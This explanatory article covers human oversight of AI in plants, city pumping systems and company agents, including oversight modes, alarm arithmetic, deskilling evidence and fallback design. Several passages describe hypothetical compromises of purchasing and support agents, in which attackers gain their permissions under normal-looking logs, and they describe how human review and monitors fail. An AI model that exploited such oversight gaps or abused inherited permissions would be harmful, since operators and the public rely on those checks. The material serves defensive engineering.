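# Human oversight of AI in industrial plants, city systems and company operations

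## Where AI sits in plants, cities and companies, and who oversees it

Human oversight of AI in operations means watching, checking, stopping and correcting AI that helps run equipment or business processes. Most of this AI is embedded AI, a learned model built into a larger system whose other parts depend on its output. For example, a controller starts a pump because a model predicts rain, or a robot arm turns because a camera model has located a part. When the model is wrong, the error shows up outside the model, such as in a street or a ledger, and a person has to notice it, trace it back and correct it.

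A lot of embedded AI sits in operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that senses or controls physical processes. NIST, the US standards institute, counts building automation, transportation systems and physical access control as OT, along with factory control systems, so even a city that owns no factory runs a lot of it.

### The levels of a plant

Engineers commonly describe operational technology (OT) with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels from the physical process up to head office. According to *What is the Purdue Model?*, Theodore J. Williams and members of an industry and Purdue University consortium developed it in the early 1990s.

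A single measurement, such as the depth of water in a tank, illustrates the levels. Level 0 contains the field devices, here a sensor that takes the reading and a motor that drives the pump. At Level 1, a programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer) compares the reading with a set value and switches the pump on. At Level 2, the reading appears on a screen where staff monitor that process and its alarms, usually as part of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. At Level 3, a database of past measurements, called a historian, stores the reading alongside others from the whole site. Firewalls and a buffer network separate OT from Level 4, the local business network, and Level 5, the corporate network, where the reading may end up in a bill or a maintenance budget.

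In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on bringing AI into such systems, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies list these uses, some established and some only potential:

| Purdue level | AI uses |
|---|---|
| 0, field devices | A source of data for training predictive models and for identifying large deviations |
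| 1, local controllers | Small pre-trained models inside some newer controllers, for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | Models that search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Predictions of maintenance needs from historian data; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | AI agents and language models for improving workflows; joint analysis of OT and business data for performance, anomalies and threats |

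In this list, a model directly controls equipment only at Level 1. At Levels 2 and 3, the output goes to a person as an alert, a forecast or a recommendation. CISA and its partners also associate predictive models with Levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text, with Levels 4 and 5, where they typically work on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and will not hold everywhere. The same agencies report that vendors now ship OT devices with AI built in, and that some of these devices may need an internet connection to function. A plant can therefore acquire AI by replacing a part.

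Cloud services have blurred the layers too. *The Purdue Model*, Mathezer's introduction for the security training institute SANS, recounts Brad Hegrat's argument at a 2019 conference that the merging of plant and business networks had made the model obsolete. Joel Langill conceded that the network architecture was probably obsolete but defended the layers as a description of how the parts fit together. Langill's point is useful for oversight because devices at lower levels have more access to critical processes and fewer protections of their own, so the level at which an AI model acts gives a first idea of how much damage it can do.

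### A pumping station, a robot cell and a purchasing agent

AI in a water pumping station sits close to the physical process. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates an LLM-based controller for a real sewer network in eastern China, where rain and sewage share the same pipes and two stations house seven pumps. Under the existing rules, a pump starts when its tank reaches a set level and stops when the water falls to a lower one. The AI controller reads water levels and flows at 13 points, rainfall records and official weather warnings. It can change which pumps run, which affects streets and rivers, and it starts them before the rain arrives to make room for storing water. In the worst of ten real rainfall events replayed in the simulation, 207,700 cubic metres of water flooded or overflowed under the existing rules, compared with 64,200 under the AI controller.

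A last check compares each proposed action with the operating rules, and a validated benchmark strategy takes over if the action fails the check. A simpler controller, fixed plan or manual procedure that takes over in this way is called a fallback. The controller fetches warnings from public websites and calls its language model over a network interface, but Mathezer advises against any internet access below Level 4. Unlike the simulation, a live installation would have to carry both kinds of traffic across that boundary to reach pumps at the bottom of the hierarchy.

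A robot cell on a factory floor combines a robot system with conveyors, clamps and process machines. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace-safety regulator, divides the robot system into the arm, its controller, a portable device for teaching it movements, and a tool such as a gripper or welding torch. The controller reads the arm's position and data about its surroundings from any cameras, scanners and force sensors. It can change the arm's path, speed and grip, and some controllers also run neighbouring machines. A conventional robot moves predictably as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, although OSHA warns that rarely used parts of a complex program can still surprise people. AI makes movement less predictable because the system can alter its program in response to sensor input. Workers within the arm's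 reach depend on the system most immediately, followed by the rest of the production line.

An AI agent can change company records without controlling any motor or valve. An agent is software in which a model, often an LLM, chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, describes a plausible hypothetical case. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. The agent can approve purchases, write to suppliers, alter contracts and release payments, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. This agent belongs at Level 4 or 5 of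 the Purdue model, but a purchasing error there can still leave a plant without treatment chemicals.

### Advice, control and the place of the human

Any of the three can be used for advice or for active control. In advisory use, the AI recommends an action and a person or a conventional system carries it out. In active control, the AI's output changes equipment, settings or records without a person approving each change. The pumping controller, for example, could display its plan on a screen or switch the pumps itself. CISA and its partners urge caution with active control because problems can grow before operators notice them. The distinction is less clear when a conventional controller applies every recommendation automatically, because the AI formally only advises but no person checks its output before the pumps respond.

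Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, sort the human's position in critical infrastructure into four modes:

| Mode | What the person does | Where the two authors would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation; the system keeps to preset limits and fallbacks | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watches a system that acts by itself, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance, steady running |
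| Human in the loop | Must approve an action before it takes effect | Restoring or reconfiguring a service; other high-consequence decisions |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for calling in people | Crises and disaster recovery |

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop as the crucial one. An action waits for approval from a person in the loop, but goes ahead unless a person on the loop stops it. For example, an AI purchasing agent that queues payments for a signature has a human in the loop. If the agent pays suppliers while a clerk watches a dashboard, the clerk is on the loop.

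The modes are simplified categories, and one system may use several at once. A pump controller might act alone in ordinary rain but need approval before taking a station out of service, all within limits that an engineer has set. For inspection robots in water systems, Sharma and Pursiainen favour a human on the loop for routine work and in the loop where a decision affects safety or continuity of service. They base this on standards and earlier literature, and did not test whether people perform well in any of these roles. Human attention is limited whatever the role, and Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

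### Four tasks and the parties that share them

In every mode, oversight consists of four tasks. Monitoring means watching the AI's inputs and outputs, and the process around it, while it runs. This includes watching for model drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. Auditing means reconstructing a decision afterwards from an audit trail, a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, versions and human actions. Intervening means stopping or overriding the AI, normally by switching to the fallback. Rolling back means returning software, settings or data to an earlier known state. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners assign much the same tasks to stages of an agent's work, with live monitoring and interruption during a job, human approval at decision steps, and auditing and reversal afterwards.

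Rollback is the most limited form of oversight because it restores software without reversing what the software has already done. An engineer can restore last month's version of a pump controller, but this won't return spilled sewage to the pipe. The engineer should also restore the controller's prompt, the written instructions to the language model, because Tian and colleagues found that merely swapping synonyms into the prompt changed how well the controller performed. Similarly, restoring a robot's earlier program doesn't heal a hand it has crushed. Mistakes in company records are the easiest of the three to reverse, but undoing a payment that has left the bank or a contract that a supplier has signed requires the other side's cooperation.

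Four parties share the work. The operator, meaning the company or city that runs the system, does most of the monitoring and intervening through its own staff. The vendor makes the model or the machine. The integrator combines several vendors' products into a working system for a particular site. The regulator sets duties, inspects and investigates.

Responsibility for oversight is most settled for robot cells. OSHA expects the manufacturer to supply information for safe operation and maintenance. The integrator analyses the hazards of the particular cell and tests it on site, and the employer verifies those tests before start-up. The employer must then keep the cell in its accepted condition, which includes repeating performance tests, measuring whether the robot still stops as it should, and comparing checksums (short codes computed from the safety settings) to see whether anyone has changed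 a setting. Employers that do their own integration have both sets of duties.

AI makes it harder to divide responsibility between vendor and operator. CISA and its partners compare the arrangement to cloud computing, where customer and provider must agree explicitly on who does what, and they split the vendor's role between the manufacturer of the AI and the supplier of the OT equipment. Without the vendor, an operator cannot easily find out how the model works, where it runs or what new faults have been discovered, or get the earlier versions of a hosted model that a rollback needs. An operator whose contract doesn't cover these can still watch the system and switch it off, but will struggle to audit or restore it. Agents make responsibility even harder to assign. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes planning, retrieval and execution agents that together wrongly approve a payment,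 leaving fragmented logs and no clear way to tell which component or design choice was at fault.

### What scale adds

Oversight is easiest when one attentive engineer watches one station. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, with over 600,000 installed during the year. The count includes robots without AI, so it indicates how many robots AI could come to control rather than how many it controls now.

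Fan-out, the number of machines or agents one person can supervise, matters when there are many of them. Suppose one person looks after 40 pumping stations, each station needs help once in an eight-hour shift, and each case takes five minutes. The work takes 200 of the shift's 480 minutes, which is manageable when calls are spread out. But in a cloudburst, all 40 stations may need help within the same 15 minutes, and the last would wait about three hours.

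A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes many units, or a unit and its backup, fail together. The cloudburst is a natural cause of this kind, and shared software creates artificial ones. Stations that run the same model share its weaknesses, and one bad update can reach them all overnight. Tian and colleagues tried four LLMs in the same workflow and found no statistically distinguishable difference in control performance over ten rainfall events. The sample is small, but it suggests that a city could spread its stations over several model suppliers without losing much performance. All the stations would still depend on the same weather warnings, though. If the fallback relies on the same tank gauge as the AI, a stuck gauge makes both fail.

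Shared suppliers spread the problem across departments and companies. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a company adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer-support tickets. An attacker compromises the component, reaches account-management functions through the agent, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Any other customer of that supplier has the same weak point, and each may have a diligent supervisor who is monitoring a different system.

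### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study can show whether people can do this work well. Zhu and Cai judge evidence against the claim it has to support. They note that a controlled physical experiment can establish that an apparatus works while revealing little about rare hazards, and that a company's account of its own product establishes that the product exists but seldom how often it fails. Evidence about oversight can be judged the same way. Theory explains why a supervisor's attention might fail, and engineering analysis shows that a switch to a fallback works under stated assumptions. Experiments can isolate a cause, usually among volunteers at a simulator. Field reports come from real plants, though often from the people who built the system. Official investigations reconstruct single failures in great detail. Incident reports and injury records cover many more cases in less detail,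 and most don't count the hours without incident. Laws and standards record what operators ought to do. Audits check what operators actually do, and surveys rely on what respondents report.

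## Theories of why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Someone who supervises reliable automation has little to do for most of a shift but must occasionally solve a difficult problem quickly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people struggle in this role. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Researchers who study the supervision of AI agents still build on her five-page paper.

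### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of the operators' work as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Mostly, the operators watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over well from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a swinging reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over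 when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

Supervisors need knowledge of the plant to find a fault, and that knowledge also fades without frequent use. People learn how a plant behaves mainly by operating it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Likewise, a clerk hired after an AI agent has taken over purchasing has never negotiated with a supplier.

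The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that preparation and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller that runs a pump faster to make up for a worn impeller will keep the water level normal until the pump reaches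 its maximum speed.

Even an alert and skilled operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions properly. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear what standard the person should apply. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The task is arguably harder with a learned model, since Bainbridge had in mind computers following rules that someone had written down.

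Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives operators the least practice. Most of this theory is reasoning supported by a handful of laboratory and simulator studies, some of which contain evidence against it. In one, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, possibly because the autopilot freed them to think.

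### Which tasks to automate, and how far

Bainbridge treated automation mostly as a single thing that either runs the process or doesn't. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four types: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In a pumping station, for instance, software might collect every reading and forecast the inflow by itself, while a person decides which pumps to run.

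For choosing and carrying out actions, they used a ten-point scale that Sheridan had developed with Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and a human on the loop to levels 6 and 7. The scale leaves out some things that matter in practice, such as the length of the veto period. Ten seconds and ten minutes are both level 6, though only ten minutes gives someone time to read a gauge.

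Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose a level of automation first by its effects on people's workload, skills and situation awareness (their grasp of what the system is doing and will do next), and then by its reliability and the consequences of errors. On this view, automating the analysis while leaving the decision to a person keeps some of the practice that Bainbridge wanted to preserve.

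Levels of automation may not predict how operators behave in a real control room. In an exchange with the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe behaviour in complex systems, and that research should move away from constrained artificial tasks. Bainbridge had already objected to an older method that assigned each task to the person or the machine, depending on which did it better, because it neglects how the two work together. Choosing a level separately for each task can have the same weakness.

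### The arithmetic of rare errors

If people can't watch for rare errors, an automatic monitor can do it and call them when needed. How useful this is depends heavily on how rare the errors are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and one of them is harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are true is

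p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of decisions that are harmful (1 in 10,000), d the detection rate (0.95) and f the false-alarm rate (0.01). Each day the monitor raises about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are true. At five minutes each, checking them all takes more than eight hours.

A supervisor who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99 times in 100. This makes it tempting to stop checking, and experiments on complacency have measured that tendency. The alarms will also arrive unevenly. An operator can manage one every quarter of an hour, but a storm or a network fault can bunch them into an alarm flood, in which more arrive than the operator can read and act on in time.

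As the AI makes fewer harmful decisions, a smaller share of the monitor's alarms are true. If the vendor cuts harmful decisions to one every ten days, the monitor still raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a thousand is true. For half the alarms to be true at the AI's original error rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless decision in 10,000, a hundred times fewer than before. These error rates alone make the operator's job difficult, and it would remain difficult for someone with perfect attention and no loss of skill.

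### One supervisor for many machines

The number of machines one person can look after is also open to calculation. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for fan-out, which in its usual form is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. The "+ 1" counts the machine being helped.

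In an illustrative fleet of 300 units, each unit needs two minutes of help after every 60 minutes alone. The fan-out, or the number of units one supervisor can handle, is 60/2 + 1 = 31, so ten supervisors could in theory cover the fleet, with almost no time to spare. Fifteen would each be busy about 65 per cent of the time. That is a sensible level because *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

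If one cause stops all 300 units at once, each supervisor has 20 to restart, and the last is not running again for 40 minutes. Driverless cars had a similar backlog when a power cut disabled a city's traffic signals. To restart everything within ten minutes, the fleet would need 60 supervisors, who would be busy only about 16 per cent of the time on an ordinary day. They would face Bainbridge's problem of staying alert with almost nothing to do, and their salaries would be hard to justify to a finance department.

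Even on an ordinary day the formula is optimistic, because it assumes that a supervisor notices every problem immediately and that no two machines need help together. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to interaction time in the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They counted the wait while the supervisor deals with another machine and the wait before the supervisor notices a problem. If these waits average four minutes in the example, fan-out falls from 31 to 11, and the fleet needs 28 supervisors instead of ten. In their simulation of people supervising military drones, waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed help. Capacity still fell by 36 per cent in a highly automated version where operators dealt only with exceptions. These percentages come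 from one simulated mission and won't transfer directly to pumps or delivery robots, but delays in noticing are likely wherever one person watches many screens.

More autonomy doesn't always raise fan-out. As Olsen and Goodrich pointed out, a robot that runs longer alone may also take longer to instruct. A designer can even lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, but this delays the work. Supervisors with many robots must also remember the state of each one, so every interaction gets harder as the fleet grows.

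### Complexity and coupling

Whether 300 units can stop together depends on how the system connects them. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow looked for the causes of accidents in such connections. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The theory uses two properties of a system.

Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways that operators can't see or can't quickly understand. For example, an AI controller might try to empty a sewer tank before a storm while a separate energy-saving model limits the pumping station's power because electricity is expensive that afternoon. The tank stays full, even though both systems work as designed and no alarm sounds.

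Tight coupling means so little slack between parts that a problem in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A tank with six hours of spare storage is loosely coupled to the street above it. If the tank has only ten minutes of storage, the street floods before an operator has built the picture of the plant that Bainbridge thought necessary.

Perrow argued that systems with both properties will sooner or later have accidents that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Extra warnings and safeguards may not help, since they add complexity and can introduce new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra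 safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. By the same reasoning, a second AI model that monitors the first is one more part that can fail or interact with the others.

Perrow's theory is hard to test. Some researchers pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues replied that these systems are loosely coupled, because controllers keep aircraft well apart and hand them over between separate sectors. They may be right, but if people classify a system only after they know its safety record, almost any record will fit the theory. Perrow's two properties are more useful for finding weak points in a particular design than for predicting how often it will fail.

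### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extends it. It is a position paper based on existing research, not a new experiment. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using and supervising agents erodes the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs. Direct evidence supports parts of the argument, while other parts extend findings from different work.

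The first explanation is that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, and asks for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is one source for this. It reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, who found agent-written code hard to review and used shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests. These are first-hand accounts from real work, though 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the interviewers, and Passi is an author of both papers. Interviews can establish that people use such shortcuts, but not how many errors get through or whether the habit gets worse over time. Other support for this "approval fatigue" is weaker, and includes a website with no named author.

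The volume problem doesn't depend on anyone's skills declining, since an expert on the first day of the job would face the same hundred false alarms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who review them, and lists lost skills as a possible later effect.

The claim that skills decline rests on data from other fields, mainly medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skills in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of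 648 in the three months afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in patient mix or season could explain some of the drop. A commentary on a different study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes its results as "a reassuring signal".

Even if AI fully explains the Polish result, the study measured how well doctors found adenomas by themselves, not whether they became worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is an overseer's job. Mitchell and colleagues also cite measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM, but writing an essay is even less like supervising an agent. It is reasonable to infer that people who lose a skill also lose the ability to oversee it, since it is hard to judge work one can no longer do, but so far the argument is an analogy.

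*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied oversight directly and found a somewhat different problem. Its 36 participants supervised a coding agent, actively running tests and inspecting outputs, but their checks didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Neither tiredness nor lost skill is needed to explain this failure. Participants' confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

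Mitchell and colleagues propose a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. In support, they cite research showing that people prefer and trust overly agreeable models. They rightly call the loop "potential", since they present no case of a deployed agent that went through it.

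One could test the main claim by planting errors in agents' work and counting how many the same people catch before and after several months as overseers. A similar group who kept doing the work by hand would serve as a comparison. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns documents to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. That difference is real, but researchers would still need to measure how far people adapt. For now, there is considerably better evidence that agents are hard to oversee than that overseeing them makes people worse at it.

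### What design can repair

Many engineers would accept most of these observations but reject the pessimism. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, adding redundant safeguards, which is among the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen the coupling between its parts. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

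Such remedies substantially change the worked examples. If a software update stops the 300 units, the operator can send it to 30 at a time. Fifteen supervisors would then have two units each to restart, and the last would be running again after four minutes. In the alarm example, a second monitor with the same error rates as the first can check everything the first one flags. About one false alarm a day then gets past both, and nearly half the remaining alarms are true, but the pair catches only about 90 per cent of harmful decisions instead of 95. These alarm figures hold only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently.

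Design affects how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. An operator who compares products by accuracy alone would miss this difference, which takes up a lot of staff time.

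Bainbridge also suggests letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. The paper recommends directly wired displays for the most important readings, so that they still work when the computer doesn't. Automatic systems should fail obviously, and should shut themselves down where doing so is simple and cheap. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators have to practise general problem-solving as well as particular responses.

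Mitchell and colleagues add remedies suited to agents. Reviewers can record their own view before seeing the agent's, which makes them less likely to simply adopt its answer. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, instead of interrupting at each step. Employers can rotate reviewers, schedule regular work without AI, and make sure nobody approves output they stand to benefit from.

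They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, citing research on baggage screening, where software inserts images of threats into X-rays. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The two positions may be compatible if reviewers know about the planted errors and the software removes any they miss before the work takes effect, but this needs testing in each workplace. Employers can also end up using records of how fast people approve things to judge them, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and staff may then learn to look busy.

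*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, the usual means of controlling human variability. It argues that few of these would work without people's ability to adapt. A procedure, for example, can't cover every situation, so someone has to recognise when it doesn't fit. Better displays and practice can therefore make automation easier to supervise, but the operator's judgement is still necessary.

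Another reply is that automation may be safer even if its supervisor is weak. This could well be true in medicine. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 46.6 per cent without. That gain of 12.5 points is about twice the 6-point drop in unaided detection in Poland. The two studies involved different patients and health systems, so combining them is only an illustration. But if both figures held in one hospital, AI would raise overall detection once doctors used it in about a third of procedures. In the sewer simulation by Tian and colleagues, the AI controller also greatly reduced flooding and overflow, and a city might accept quite a few unnoticed mistakes in return.

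The comparison with medicine leaves out when the automation is likely to fail. A hospital whose AI is switched off for a day still sees ordinary patients, but a pumping station is most likely to lose its sensors, network or power in a severe storm, when the pumps matter most. Fewer errors on average can therefore accompany a worse disaster. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the process should not be built.

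## How engineers monitor an AI controller and switch to a fallback

An AI controller in a plant is normally surrounded by several layers of simpler equipment that can act without waiting for a person. A sewage pumping station with one storage tank can illustrate all these layers. The AI sets the pump speed, and the tank overflows when its level reaches 5.0 metres. All figures for this station are illustrative.

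| Layer | In the pumping station | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Output limits | The pumps may change speed by at most 10 percentage points a minute | A harmful command within the limits |
| Input checks | The local controller rejects level readings that are frozen, late or physically impossible | A gauge that is wrong by a plausible amount |
| Drift detection | A statistical test compares forecast inflow with measured inflow | A sudden failure |
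| Independent monitor | A separate program checks whether the tank could still recover from a bad command | Anything its model of the tank leaves out |
| Fallback controller | The pumps start and stop at fixed levels | More water than the pumps can move |
| Safety shutdown | A float switch with its own wiring acts at a very high level | A jammed float |

### Limits and input checks

Output limits belong in the conventional controller that receives the AI's commands, where a fault in the AI can't alter them. An engineer can also forbid combinations, such as all pumps off while the tank level is above 3.5 metres. The conventional controller rejects a forbidden command or changes it to a permitted one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term shielding for this, as opposed to switching to another controller. Shielding keeps the AI running,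 but it can hide a fault, just as a controller can hide a worn pump by running it faster. Engineers should therefore log how often the controller rejects or changes a command.

Engineers can catch many bad inputs by checking whether readings are physically plausible. If the water can't rise faster than 0.15 metres a minute, a half-metre jump between readings a minute apart means a fault in the gauge or the network. A reading that stays exactly the same for ten minutes while the pumps run is just as suspicious.

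Monitors also need to check that an AI controller's commands arrive on time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a neural network to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The network ran under Linux, which can delay its commands, so a separate monitor checked for a new command every two milliseconds.

### Detecting drift with a cumulative sum

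A model can lose accuracy even when no single prediction looks wrong. For instance, new housing upstream might make every inflow forecast slightly too low. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small errors like these until the total is large enough to notice.

Let x be the forecast error in a given hour, μ its normal average and σ its normal standard deviation, a measure of scatter. The test computes z = (x − μ)/σ for each hour n and updates a running total:

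C(n) = max(0, C(n − 1) + z(n) − k), with an alarm when C(n) > h

The total starts at zero. Subtracting k pulls it back towards zero while the forecasts are normal. The "max" stops it from going negative, so a long run of good forecasts can't cancel out later bad ones. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects errors in the other direction.

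An example in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. The readings normally average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, but after the seventh reading the average rises to about 56.5. None of the next five readings is two standard deviations above the old average, but the running total climbs to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and then 5.91, which exceeds h and sets off the alarm.

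The chapter also compares CUSUM with a Shewhart chart, which looks at each reading separately and raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the average:

| Shift in the average | Readings before an alarm, Shewhart chart | Readings before an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A CUSUM chart detects small shifts much sooner than a Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms, but the Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large shifts. Plants often run both charts.

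Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) gives the classical limit on this trade-off, which holds when false alarms are rare:

shortest worst-case average delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of readings between false alarms, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the readings differ before and after the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that each reading after the change adds D to the evidence on average, so weaker changes take longer to detect. For normally distributed readings that shift by one standard deviation, D is 1/2, and making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 4.6 readings. For a shift half that size, D is 1/8 and the added delay is about 18 readings.

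These figures assume that successive errors are independent, which is doubtful for a sewer, where one storm can push several hours of forecasts off in the same direction. Bourazas gives an example of a CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm every 200 readings, which raises one every 38 when neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and apply the test to what remains.

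A city with 40 stations that tests hourly errors with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would get about two false alarms a day even if the errors were independent. A maintenance engineer could handle that many. Detecting a one-σ shift would take about ten hours, or ten minutes if the test ran every minute. This is fast enough to schedule retraining but too slow to stop an overflow.

### Why a person cannot be the last barrier

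Suppose the AI wrongly stops the pumps when the water is at 4.0 metres, and the worst-case inflow raises it by 0.15 metres a minute. The remaining metre below the top of the tank fills in 6 minutes 40 seconds. An operator needs one minute to notice, four to work out what is wrong and two to send a start command. After those seven minutes, the tank has been overflowing for 20 seconds. If the pumps take another two minutes to reach full flow, the overflow lasts at least 2 minutes 20 seconds.

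An automatic switch has to allow for its own delay, the pumps' delay and the error of the gauge. If the monitor takes up to half a minute to respond and the gauge may read 0.05 metres too low, the switch must act at or below this level:

overflow level − rate of rise × (monitor delay + pump delay) − gauge error

= 5.0 − 0.15 × (0.5 + 2) − 0.05 = 4.575 metres

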